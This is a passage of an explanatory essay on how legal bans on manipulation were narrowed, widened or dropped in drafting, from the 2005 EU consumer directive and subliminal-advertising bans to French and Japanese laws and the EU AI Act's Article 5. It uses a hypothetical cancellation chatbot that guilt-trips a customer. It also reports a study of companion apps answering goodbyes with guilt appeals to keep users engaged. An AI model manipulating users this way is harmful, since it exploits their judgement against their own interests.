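# Why legal definitions of manipulation get narrowed or dropped during drafting

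## What does the law mean by manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that changes what a person decides by getting around or exploiting their judgement instead of giving them reasons. Laws on advertising, consumer contracts, online platforms and, more recently, artificial intelligence restrict some kinds of it. They use names such as unfair commercial practices, subliminal techniques, and dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. Lawmakers have seldom tried to ban manipulation outright. Where they have tried to ban some kinds, the wording has tended to change during drafting, and clauses may be narrowed, occasionally widened, and sometimes dropped. One explanation is that manipulation is hard to define. Another is that companies and governments with something to lose push for less restriction. Judging between these explanations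 requires reading the definitions closely to see what each word includes or excludes.

### Four replies to a customer

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to handle cancellations of a monthly subscription, and a customer writes that she wants to leave. The chatbot might answer that an annual plan would cost her a third less. If that is true, the answer is persuasion, which is influence through reasons, evidence or open appeals, and the law permits it. If the chatbot says she will forfeit a refund by cancelling today, when she will not, that is deception, which works by planting a false belief. If it threatens to report her to a debt collector although she owes no money, that is coercion, because the threat is meant to leave her no acceptable alternative. Or the chatbot might say it is hurt that she is leaving after all these months together. This message contains no threat and no information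 about the subscription. If it keeps her paying, it does so through guilt, and lawmakers find this case difficult.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) makes roughly these distinctions and lists guilt-tripping among the kinds of emotional pressure that could influence a user. It adds exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances, as the company would if it sent the hurt message only to customers who seemed lonely. It also acknowledges that the categories can overlap. If a chatbot has no feelings, its claim to be hurt is false, so a court might treat the message as deception and never consider whether it was manipulation. Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden, since a customer can recognize the message's purpose and still feel too guilty to leave.

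Messages like this one are already common. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps, most of which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. A language model played the user, chatted for four turns and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of the farewells, the app answered with one of six tactics, including guilt appeals and hints of something the user was about to miss. In separate experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The 37% measures propensity, or how often a system uses manipulative techniques, while the 14-fold rise measures efficacy, or how much those techniques change what people believe or do. These users were ending a chat rather than a paid contract, a difference that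 can matter in consumer law.

### The elements of a definition

A legal definition of manipulation may contain up to seven elements. Few laws use all of them.

| Element | What the drafter has to settle | In the cancellation case |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Which means of influence count? | An appeal to guilt |
| Awareness | Must the person be unaware of the influence? | She reads the message but may not notice its pull |
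| Intent | Must someone mean to manipulate? | Staff may have written the line, or the model may have learned it |
| Effect on the decision | Must the choice change, or be likely to? | She keeps the subscription |
| Harm | What damage, and how much of it? | One more monthly fee |
| Protected persons | Does the ban cover everyone or certain groups? | An adult with no evident vulnerability |
| Scope | Which businesses, systems and decisions? | A consumer contract, handled by a chatbot |

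A one-line draft might say that no business may use emotional pressure to keep a customer from cancelling. A company would break this rule by sending a message that uses such pressure, even if the customer cancels anyway. If the rule said only that no business may keep a customer from cancelling, it would also ban keeping a customer by truthfully offering a cheaper plan. It is therefore hard to leave out a description of the forbidden means unless another element of the rule keeps such offers legal.

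If the definition also requires that the customer be unaware of the influence, the outcome depends on what counts as a subliminal technique. In the narrow sense, it is a stimulus the person cannot consciously perceive, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice. This customer read the message, so the company has not broken the rule. In the broad sense, the term covers any influence whose working the person is unaware of. The case then depends on whether she noticed how her guilt was affecting her decision, which is hard to prove either way.

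If the law requires that the message actually changed a customer's decision, somebody has to establish what she would have done without it. Gabriel and colleagues note that it may be impossible to trace a person's belief or action to a single influence. "Likely to change her decision" is easier to prove. A regulator could try to do so with an experiment of the kind De Freitas and colleagues ran, comparing customers who receive the message with customers who do not.

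A harm threshold, meaning the kind and amount of damage that must occur or be likely before a ban applies, can leave the draft covering almost nothing. The customer has lost only one monthly fee, which may be too little to meet the threshold even if the company gains a great deal across a million customers. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) made this objection to the first version of the EU's AI law in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, arguing that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold. They suggested that legislators look at tests that don't require harm, such as the Canadian privacy rule that an organisation may use personal data only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Such a test gives judges more discretion, which makes it harder for companies to know in advance what is allowed.

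The remaining elements can exclude whole groups of people or businesses. If the ban protects only children and people with disabilities, it doesn't cover this customer. If it applies only to online platforms, it doesn't cover a gym that runs the same chatbot on its own website. Drafters can also narrow a law with a carve-out, a provision that exempts certain cases, often because another law covers them.

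Adding words to a legal definition of manipulation can narrow or widen a ban. A condition added with "and" narrows it, because an enforcer has to prove every condition, while an alternative added with "or" widens it. For example, changing "emotional pressure" to "emotional pressure or false urgency" makes the ban cover more conduct.

### The Directive of 2005

Later European drafts borrow much of their vocabulary from the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which governs how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. Its main provision is a general clause, a broad prohibition that courts and regulators apply case by case. Under Article 5, a practice is unfair if it both falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care and good faith expected of an honest trader, and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort,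 the economic behaviour of the average consumer.

The Directive defines material distortion in two steps. The trader uses a practice "to appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", and this causes the consumer to take a "transactional decision" that he or she would not otherwise have taken. The impairment step separates manipulation from persuasion. Offering a cheaper plan may well change a customer's mind, but it leaves her better informed, and a recital to the Directive expressly protects incentives and other accepted marketing that influence people without impairing their ability to decide. Transactional decisions include keeping a product, exercising a contractual right and refraining from acting, so a customer who gives up on cancelling has taken one. The 2005 text is less clear on whether a person who merely lingers in a chat has taken one. The European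 Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive while keeping its substance, would settle this by counting continued use of a service as a transactional decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

In law, the average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The European Parliament and Council added that national courts use their own judgement, not a statistical test, to determine how such a person would typically react. An experiment showing that one customer in five stays because of the hurt message would be evidence, but it would not decide the case. A judge could reasonably think that a circumspect adult would not keep paying to spare a chatbot's feelings. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future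 of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, adds that the average consumer may be of little use as a standard when an AI system tailors its messages to one individual.

For vulnerable consumers, the court assesses a practice from the perspective of the average member of the affected group. This applies where the practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable group, whose members are especially susceptible because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably foresee this. The list does not include loneliness or recent bereavement. The proposed replacement would keep age and credulity and replace infirmity with disability. It would also add, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair judgement, so a bereaved customer could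 qualify. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's situation as well as from membership of a category.

The Directive spells out the general clause in rules on misleading practices, which cover much of what this section has called deception, and rules on aggressive ones. A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. The factors for a court to weigh include "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to ending a contract. One sad message is hardly a barrier, but ten in a row might be if the customer has to answer each one before the chatbot will process her request.

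Finally, the European Parliament and Council drew up a blacklist of 31 specific practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, without proof of effect. Item 30 is very close to the running example. It forbids a trader from explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer does not buy. The legislators of 2005 had therefore already dealt with human sellers using guilt as a sales technique. But a chatbot has no livelihood, and the customer is leaving, not buying, so the hurt message probably falls outside item 30 and the enforcer has to go back to the general clause. A blacklist is easy for enforcers to apply, but traders can easily design around it. Only the legislature can amend the Directive's list, whereas the proposed replacement would let the Commission add new dark patterns itself.

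### Intent and effect

An intent standard makes a practice unlawful only if someone meant to manipulate, while an effect standard requires only that the practice had that result or was likely to. The Directive mostly follows the effect standard. Article 11 lets courts stop a practice without proof that the trader acted intentionally or negligently, or that anyone lost money. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the practice need only be likely to influence the average consumer's decision. A few items on the blacklist do depend on the trader's purpose, such as bait and switch, where the trader advertises one product "with the intention of promoting a different product".

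The choice between the standards matters a good deal for chatbots. If a manager wrote the line about hurt feelings, a court can examine that manager's intention. But the company may have only trained the model to retain as many customers as possible, and training may have produced guilt-inducing messages because they kept customers from leaving. Gabriel and colleagues describe how manipulation can arise this way, from a badly specified objective or from design meant to keep users engaged. The company would then escape liability under an intent standard, unless a court inferred intent from the fact that managers saw the messages and left them in place. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also point out that few vendors would admit they intended to distort anyone's behaviour.

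Still, requiring intent protects a business from liability for reactions it could not foresee, and it fits the ordinary understanding of manipulation as something done on purpose. A standard based on effect needs a further condition, because good arguments change decisions too. The condition could be an impaired ability to decide, as in the Directive, but much then depends on how a court interprets "impaired".

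### How a draft becomes law

In the European Union, normally only the Commission, the executive, can propose legislation. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each take a position and amend the text. Negotiators from the three institutions then work out a compromise in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council adopt the result. For the 2005 Directive, the Parliament gave its first opinion in April 2004, the Council adopted a common position that November, and both approved the final text the following spring. Member states must write a directive's rules into national law, whereas a regulation applies directly.

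The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and neither the Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it yet. Some narrowing can happen even before a proposal is published. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the Act's article on such advertising does not include that ban.

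Much of a definition can appear outside the binding articles, in recitals or guidelines. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of the law, give reasons for the articles and help courts interpret them, but cannot create a prohibition of their own. The Commission later issues guidelines explaining how it understands the law, though the Court of Justice is free to disagree. The AI Act, for instance, bans certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques without defining them, and the Future of Privacy Forum shows how the Commission's guidelines fill that gap. A phrase dropped from an article may therefore survive in a recital, with less legal force.

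In the United States, Congress and every state legislature except Nebraska's have two chambers. A member introduces a bill in one chamber, where a committee may amend it, approve it or never take it up, which is how most bills end. If the full chamber passes the bill, it goes through the same process in the other chamber. Both must agree on identical wording before the president or governor signs or vetoes it. A bill still pending when the legislative term ends expires, though its sponsor may reintroduce it, often with changes. Some statutes also require an agency to write regulations, which, unlike the Commission's guidelines, bind the companies they cover.

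## Why did earlier bans on subliminal advertising and mental manipulation shrink?

Legislators tried to ban hidden influence decades before the term "dark pattern" existed. Some targeted advertisers, whom the public suspected of using subliminal messages. Others targeted cult leaders through criminal law, which requires more precise wording than consumer law. Several of these bans never passed, and a constitutional court struck one down. Legislators amended others before passing them, but did not always narrow them.

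### Subliminal advertising in the United States

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, told a press conference that he had flashed the slogans "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. He said the experiment had run for six weeks that summer and that sales of both products had gone up. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* puts each flash at three milliseconds, while Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* puts it at 1/3,000 of a second, about a ninth as long. Either is too short to read, so the technique was subliminal in the narrow sense.

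The claim caused an outcry. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban the technique, but none passed. Vicary could not reproduce the result under controlled conditions, and in 1962 he admitted to the magazine *Advertising Age* that his data were "too small to be meaningful", as Discover recounts. In the same interview he called the invention a "gimmick", according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*.

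Broadcasters had acted by then. In late 1957 the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that the industry's television code board had questioned the visual technique, while two radio stations were already trying versions in sound. WCCO in Minneapolis used "Phantom Spots" to promote its programmes and public service projects, and KLTI in Longview, Texas, was selling something similar to advertisers. In June 1958 the American networks and the National Association of Broadcasters banned subliminal advertisements. The Straight Dope suggests that because the technique did not seem to work, the advertising industry lost nothing by denouncing it and could repair an image damaged by Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders*. A panel at the American Psychological Association's convention that year found no "visible danger" to the public. The industry's ban and the apparent lack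 of danger probably did more to stop the bills than any problem of wording, because they left Congress with little reason to define "subliminal". A statute would also have had to comply with the constitutional protection of speech.

The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, returned to the subject after complaints about a toy commercial that flashed the words "Get it". In a public notice of 24 January 1974, it declared subliminal broadcasts contrary to the public interest, reasoning that they are meant to deceive whether or not they work. This standard requires intent but not an effect, which nobody had shown. The policy's entry in the federal regulations, which FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* reproduces, contains only citations to the notice and to an information bulletin of November 1977, with no definition or penalty.

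The Commission has also waived the policy, which Time dates to 1957. Time reported that the Commission made an emergency exception for a Midwestern station, apparently KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas, so that police hunting a serial killer could use a hidden message to try to get him to call. When a Republican campaign commercial briefly showed the word "RATS" in 2000, the Commission made inquiries and closed the matter without a penalty.

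### Six words in a European directive

The Council of the European Communities adopted the Television without Frontiers Directive on 3 October 1989. Article 10 provides that "Advertising shall not use subliminal techniques". The Council defined surreptitious advertising, the disguised display of products in programmes, but not "subliminal techniques".

The clause was probably easy to adopt for several reasons. The Directive was meant to let a channel licensed in one member state reach viewers in all the others, which required common minimum rules on advertising. No broadcaster was known to earn money from subliminal messages, so nobody had much reason to oppose the clause or question its scope. The rule also bound licensed companies that answered to a regulator, and it carried no prison penalty. These explanations are inferences from the setting, but they fit what happened in the United States,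 where the industry gave up the same practice without a law.

Because the Council left the term "subliminal" open, national legislators could interpret it differently. The British Communications Act 2003 forbids broadcasters to use techniques that convey a message to viewers or influence their minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". The words "fully aware" broaden the ban towards the wider sense of subliminal. Taken literally, they would cover much ordinary advertising, such as background music chosen to make a car look desirable. If a regulator tried to apply them that way, the industry would soon raise objections that it had no reason to raise when the law passed.

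The European ban on subliminal advertising has been extended to more media since 1989, with almost no change to its wording. A 2007 revision extended it from television advertising to all audiovisual commercial communications, including those in on-demand services, and a 2018 revision added advertisements that video-sharing platforms sell or arrange themselves. The ban is now in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. There is little sign that it has been enforced. The Court of Justice interpreted the neighbouring ban on surreptitious advertising in a Greek case in 2011, but it seems never to have had to decide what a subliminal technique is. The ban's survival is therefore weak evidence that its definition works, since hardly anyone has tested it. That may matter more in future, because the AI Act also uses the word "subliminal" and Scientific American reports newer research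 in which subliminal advertisements influenced people, but only under certain circumstances.

### Plagio in Italy

A criminal offence has to meet a stricter standard of definiteness. People must be able to tell in advance what the law punishes, and a judge must not be free to invent the offence afterwards. In Italy, this principle rests on Article 25 of the Constitution. The Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) applied it to manipulation in *Sentenza 96/1981* (1981), which abolished the crime of *plagio*.

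For two thousand years the word "plagio" had meant stealing or enslaving people, but Italy's Penal Code of 1930 gave it a new meaning. Under Article 603, anyone who brought a person under his power and reduced that person to "a total state of subjection" faced five to fifteen years in prison. The draft had been a little more specific, requiring subjection that totally suppressed the victim's individual liberty, and had set the maximum at ten years. A large majority of the parliamentary commission that examined the draft thought the new offence too vague and voted to merge it with the existing crime of slavery. Lawyers' bodies in Naples and Rome and the Naples court of appeal also denied that there was a separate crime to define.

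The justice minister, Alfredo Rocco, ignored the vote, and the final text left out the words about liberty. Rocco gave no reason for the cut, which Italy's Constitutional Court found odd, and his report to the king still commented on the old wording. His comments had already made the draft less strict than it looked by explaining that a victim might keep some freedom, such as to move about or write letters, and still count as totally subjected.

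For forty years prosecutors hardly used the article, and every trial ended without a conviction for *plagio*. In 1961 the Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, held that the domination could be purely psychological and that "almost" complete suppression of the victim's freedom to decide was enough. The only conviction came in Rome in July 1968, against Aldo Braibanti, a gay writer whom prosecutors accused of enslaving the minds of two young men. Higher courts upheld it in 1969 and 1971. The case caused a furious debate among lawyers and doctors. Members of both chambers introduced bills to repeal the article, but a constitutional challenge ended it instead. In 1978 a judge investigating Emilio Grasso, a Catholic priest, asked the Corte costituzionale whether the crime was compatible with the Constitution.

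The judges held that a criminal law must use intelligible terms and describe something that a court can verify with the knowledge of the day. A clear law against an imaginary act would still fail, because a judge who convicted under it would have to assume that the act had happened. Article 603 failed on both counts. Nobody had identified how one person could reduce another to total subjection, and no court had ever established that anyone was in such a state. Judges who accepted "almost total" subjection as enough were applying a different offence from the one in the code.

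The court's most far-reaching argument was that judges had no reliable way to tell persuasion from what Italian lawyers called suggestion. On the usual account, a persuaded person can still weigh the arguments and refuse, whereas suggestion works directly and irresistibly. But everyone is suggestible to some degree, and no scale shows how strong an influence must be to overcome free will. The target may also have been ready to accept the idea already. The court thought that a judge who looked at the results instead would end up asking whether the person now behaved in a socially approved way. Love affairs, religious vocations, political commitments and bonds between teachers and pupils can all involve blind devotion. The court warned that under Article 603, any of them could become a crime once society considered it deviant. Braibanti's conviction suggests that this worry was not just theoretical.

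To save the article, lawyers for the complainants proposed that *plagio* required the victim to be isolated from other people and to feel deprived once the relationship ended. The judges replied that nothing in the text supported this reading. The end of any close relationship causes some pain, they said, and there was no objective measure of how much pain would prove prior subjection. They compared the article to a drifting mine and struck it down on 9 April 1981, without needing to decide whether it also violated freedom of expression.

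The Article 603 case is limited evidence about bans on manipulation in general, because the text was unusually bare. It required an effect on the victim, set at an impossible level, but it did not describe a technique or require any harm beyond the subjection itself. The argument about persuasion and suggestion would also weaken a fuller definition, but less, because a court could rely on the other elements. Italy's parliament adopted roughly that kind of definition in 2003, when it rewrote the crime of slavery. The new Article 600 punishes keeping a person in "continuous subjection", but only where the offender forces the victim into labour, sexual services, begging or other exploitation, and does so by one of the listed means, which include violence, deception and taking advantage of psychological inferiority.

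### Mental manipulation in France

In December 1999 the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, unanimously passed a bill by Senator Nicolas About that would have let the President dissolve dangerous groups with repeated criminal convictions. The bill did not cover manipulation. Members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, wanted to go further. In March 2000, Doligé, Abrioux and colleagues (2000) proposed a specific offence of mental manipulation in *Proposition de loi tendant à créer un délit de manipulation mentale*. Picard, Ayrault and colleagues (2000) followed in May with another bill, *Proposition de loi tendant à renforcer la prévention et la répression*. On 22 June the Assemblée rewrote About's bill to include the offence.

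*Rapport N° 192* (About, 2001) sets out the practical argument made by Catherine Picard, who steered the text through the Assemblée. France already punished the fraudulent abuse of a person's ignorance or weakness, but that offence protected only minors and people who were already vulnerable through age, illness or similar causes. Most people who join a cult are healthy adults. The offence was also classed as a property crime, so it covered only material losses. Prosecutions for fraud or sexual offences often failed because the followers had consented. The new offence therefore applied whether the victim acted "against his will or not".

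The law committee of the Sénat heard the objections on 8 November 2000. Chief Rabbi Joseph Sitruk said that any speaker who naturally held an audience might be charged with mental manipulation. Dalil Boubakeur, rector of the Paris Mosque, wondered whether courts would treat conversion as manipulation. Jean Vernette, speaking for the Catholic bishops, said that nobody then regarded fasting, enclosure and vows of obedience as manipulation, but that opinion could change, and he feared that judges would end up defining the "religiously correct". Jean-Arnold de Clermont, president of the Protestant Federation, thought the criteria much too vague and the existing laws sufficient if prosecutors used them. According to CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions, he repeatedly called the proposal "dangerous". Antoine Thiard, who represented UNADFI, a federation of associations that help victims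 of cults and their families, supported the proposal but had doubts about the name, conceding that people could describe some commercial advertising as mental manipulation too.

The government had also consulted the national human rights commission, which gave its opinion on 21 September 2000. The commission found that the draft respected freedom of thought and religion, since it did not punish mere membership of a group. Its main objection was that the offence of abuse of weakness already covered most of the conduct. It therefore advised against a separate crime of mental manipulation, and recommended moving the existing offence out of the property crimes and increasing the penalties for leaders of cults.

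About followed this advice and went further. He dropped the new offence and extended the old one to people in a state of "psychological or physical subjection" caused by pressure or by techniques likely to alter their judgement. The Assemblée accepted this version on 30 May 2001, as *La création d'un délit de manipulation mentale* recounts, and it became the About-Picard law of 12 June 2001. The wording changed again in 2024.

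| | Assemblée, June 2000 | Law of June 2001 | Law of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Using pressure, or techniques likely to alter judgement | Fraudulently abusing the subjection they produce | Placing or keeping someone in that subjection, or abusing it |
| Pressure | Serious and repeated | Serious or repeated | Serious or repeated |
| Setting | Inside a group that creates or exploits dependence | Anywhere, with higher penalties for leaders of such groups | Anywhere, with higher penalties for leaders of such groups and for acts online |
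| Harm | A seriously harmful act or abstention | A seriously harmful act or abstention | A seriously harmful act or abstention, or serious damage to health |

The 2001 law was narrower than the Assemblée's draft in one respect and wider in others. Using the techniques was no longer enough, because a prosecutor now had to prove that the victim was in a state of subjection and that the accused had fraudulently abused it. But the law applied to a lone guru, a relative or a business partner as well as to a group. It also covered pressure that was serious or repeated, where the draft had required both. The representative of another victims' association had asked for this change at the hearing, though About prints the phrase with "and" in one place and "or" in another. The law kept the draft's phrase about techniques likely to alter a person's judgement, arguably its vaguest.

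UNADFI's *Panorama des décisions rendues en matière d'abus de faiblesse* (2015) surveyed the judgments and found that courts were starting to define parts of the offence that the law had left unclear. In February 2016 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, held that the law's text was clear and precise enough to apply without arbitrariness.

This is close to the opposite of the Italian ruling, although the French text also relies on altered judgement. The difference is partly that French judges must also find that someone abused the subjection and led the victim towards a seriously harmful act, which gives them more evidence to consider. They also view expert evidence differently. A supporter of the 2000 draft had told the Sénat that a psychiatric assessment of the victim would be needed in any case and would protect civil liberties. UNADFI also notes that an expert can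 help establish whether someone's judgement was altered, whereas the Italian judges doubted that medicine could make that distinction at all.

### The French offence comes back

Thiard also argued in 2000 that this kind of manipulation has two steps, in which someone first weakens a person and then exploits the weakness. The About-Picard law punished only the second step. In November 2023 the government proposed to punish the first as well, explaining in its bill, published by the Sénat, that the existing offence did not directly cover the state of subjection itself.

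The Conseil d'Etat, the government's legal adviser, examined the plan in its *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2023). It said parliament had chosen the abuse offence in 2001 because mental manipulation could not be defined without intruding disproportionately on personal liberty. The record from 2000 only partly supports that explanation. Religious leaders did make the liberty argument, and the senators listened to them, but the human rights commission had found no such intrusion and had mainly complained of duplication.

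The Conseil d'Etat nevertheless accepted the new offence. It had objected to the very wide scope of the first version, so the government limited the text to direct pressure on an identified person, which would exclude general statements on social media. The Conseil then considered the offence compatible with the principle that crimes must be clearly defined.

The law committee of the Sénat deleted the article at first reading. It argued that the balance struck in 2001 was not obsolete and that the bill treated every form of psychological control alike, which risked weakening the existing law on domestic violence. A later report by the Sénat repeated these reasons. Supporters in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale defended the offence as a useful update of a law more than twenty years old. The Assemblée restored the article in February 2024, and a joint committee failed to find a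 compromise. According to the Sénat, the deputies complained that the senators had severely cut the bill. The government then gave the Assemblée the last word, as the French constitution allows.

The final law, the Journal officiel's *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024), punishes placing or keeping a person in subjection with up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. The penalty rises to five years and €750,000 in some cases, such as when the offender acts online or through a digital medium. The word "direct", which had reassured the government's advisers, is not in the new article.

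Within 24 years, France rejected an offence of producing psychological subjection and then adopted one that used much of the same language. The harm threshold explains little of this change, because the 2000 draft had already required a seriously harmful act. By the second attempt, judges knew the vocabulary from two decades of case law, and this time the government backed the offence against the Sénat. If "mental manipulation" had been impossible to define in 2000, familiarity and a determined majority should not have been enough to bring its substance back.

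### A duty of consideration in Japan

Japanese legislators had to make the same choice quickly after a gunman killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022. The suspect told police that he held a grudge against the Unification Church, to which his mother had given ruinous sums, and that he believed Abe had ties to it. Opposition parties called for a ban on soliciting donations from people under "mind control". The government replied that the term was too hard to define in law. It added that donors in that state may insist they gave freely, which makes a violation hard to prove.

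Article 4 of the law that parliament passed on 10 December 2022 prohibits specific practices that distress a donor into giving, such as refusing to leave the donor's home, exploiting romantic feelings, or claiming through spiritual insight that only a donation will avert serious misfortune. An organisation that ignores an official order to stop these practices can face criminal penalties. What remained of the mind-control ban became a duty of consideration in Article 3. Organisations must take care that their solicitation does not suppress a person's free will and make it difficult to judge properly whether to donate. They must also avoid endangering the livelihood of the donor's family.

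The opposition wanted Article 3 to be a prohibition. Instead, it got the word "sufficient" added before "consideration", and a provision that lets the authorities issue recommendations to an organisation that neglects the duty and name it publicly if it does not comply. Breaching the duty itself carries no criminal penalty.

Even so, the softer wording has had some effect in civil cases. On 11 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of the family of an elderly woman who had given the church more than 100 million yen and signed a promise never to sue. The judges declared the promise void and sent the claim for damages back to the Tokyo High Court. They told that court to decide whether the solicitation was unlawful by considering how far it had impaired her ability to judge properly whether to give, and how far the donations had endangered her family's livelihood. Article 3 lists essentially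 the same considerations, which are now part of a test for damages.

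## How did the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation change during drafting?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly sets stricter rules for riskier systems, but Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, starting with manipulation. This ban went through five main versions between April 2021 and June 2024. The Commission narrowed it sharply before publishing its official proposal. The Council and the Parliament later restored much of what the Commission had cut, though the Parliament also insisted on a more serious degree of harm.

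| Element | Leaked draft, April 2021 | Commission, 21 April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | "Choice architectures" and other parts of an interface | "Subliminal techniques" | "Subliminal techniques" | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | As Parliament |
| Awareness | No condition | "Beyond a person's consciousness" | As Commission | Condition applies to subliminal techniques only | As Parliament |
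| Intent | No condition | "In order to" distort | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Effect on the decision | Person acts, decides or forms an opinion | Material distortion of behaviour, undefined | As Commission | Material distortion, defined by an impaired ability to decide | As Parliament |
| Harm | "Detriment" | Physical or psychological, actual or likely | Physical or psychological, actual or "reasonably likely" | "Significant harm" of any kind, actual or likely | "Significant harm" of any kind, actual or "reasonably likely" |
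| Protected persons | The person manipulated | That person or another | As Commission | Adds groups | As Parliament |
| Scope: exceptions in the article | Public security | None | None | Approved therapy, with consent | None |

### The leaked draft

hervecausse.info's *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), a post on a French legal blog, reproduces the draft that leaked about a week before the official proposal. It would have banned AI systems that manipulate what people do, think or decide by means of "choice architectures" or other parts of a user interface, if this led them to act, decide or form an opinion "to their detriment". A choice architecture is the way a designer arranges and presents options, for example by making one button large and another hard to find. The ban therefore reached dark patterns, as long as an AI system was involved. A second clause covered systems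 that use information or predictions about people to target their "vulnerabilities or special circumstances".

This wording would probably have covered the chatbot that tells a customer it is hurt when she tries to cancel. The message is part of the interface, and if it works, she keeps paying for a service she no longer wants. An enforcer would not have needed to show that she was unaware of the influence, that anyone at the company intended it, or that she lost more than a monthly fee.

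The Commission's draft also left "manipulates" undefined, so only the detrimental result separated manipulation from persuasion. A shopper who buys an overpriced phone after seeing an honest, attractive advertisement also makes a decision to her detriment. Recital 21 added that the person must have behaved or decided in a way that "they would not have taken otherwise", but the article omitted this condition, which does not exclude the phone advertisement anyway. The drafters left themselves a bracketed note to recheck the recitals after settling the articles. They also included an exception for manipulation authorised by law to protect public security, subject to safeguards for other people's rights.

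Policy analyst Daniel Leufer questioned the word "detriment", asking in the BBC's *Europe seeks to limit use of AI in society* how anyone would determine what is to a person's detriment and who would assess it. The law firm Hogan Lovells observed in *AI Algorithms Part 2* that the definitions were broad enough to affect many kinds of companies operating online. Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital rights at University College London, told the BBC that technology firms using AI "to manipulate users" might have to change their practices. A few months later, Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the official version "may have little practical impact".

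### The official proposal

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed to ban AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" in order to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The hurt message now fell outside the ban because the customer could read it, the company might never have meant to distort her behaviour, and she lost only money. The Commission had also removed the mention of opinions, so a system that changed what people believe was outside the ban unless it also aimed to change what they do.

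The Commission also widened the ban by dropping the exception for public security and by counting harm to a third person, such as someone the manipulated person injures.

The Commission did not explain why it abandoned the leaked wording. A spokesperson told CNBC that any text seen before adoption was by definition not "legitimate" (Verdict, 2021). Public criticism is unlikely to have caused the change, because the proposal came only about a week after the leak. The Commission did defend the narrow scope in the memorandum accompanying the proposal, arguing that existing rules on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could deal with other manipulation of adults.

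This defence is reasonable for companies that manipulate their customers, since the 2005 Directive already covered them. It is weaker for political campaigns or employers, whose conduct is mostly outside consumer law. The vagueness of "detriment" was also a difficulty, but the Directive's definition of material distortion offered a more precise test. The Commission borrowed the phrase "materially distort" without its definition. Neither problem required the Commission to limit the ban to subliminal techniques, so political considerations may have played a part.

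In public, the Commission continued to describe the ban more broadly than its text allowed, saying the proposal would outlaw systems that "manipulate human behaviour to circumvent users' free will", as quoted in Research Professional News' *Ethical studies of artificial intelligence systems that “distort” human behaviour*. Two examples that officials used in briefings, both recounted by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, give a better idea of the ban's scope. In one, an employer plays an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabins to keep them driving longer than is healthy and safe, and uses AI to find the most effective frequency. In the other, a doll with a voice assistant encourages a child to take up increasingly dangerous challenges, presented as a game. The doll illustrates the companion ban in Article 5(1)(b), which covered exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability.

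The truck example meets every condition, since the driver cannot hear the sound, the employer intends it to work and exhaustion causes crashes. But nobody seems to have done this. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the examples "border on the fantastical", and their main complaint was that manipulation remained legal as long as it was unlikely to harm an individual. They compared this with the law on partner violence, which increasingly considers patterns of control instead of isolated incidents.

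They also pointed out that a recital excluded distortion caused by factors outside the system and beyond the control of its provider or user. In their view, this exempted harm arising from a system's interaction with its users, such as when a dating app learns to make discriminatory recommendations from people's ratings. Responsibility was unclear when one company's system classified people by emotion and another company used the result to harm them. The proposal banned both the sale and use of manipulative systems, but a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation.

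### The Council brings in an effect standard

The national governments worked on the text for about a year and a half. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, drafted the first compromise on Article 5. France and then the Czech Republic took over. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the result on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it as the Council's position on 6 December.

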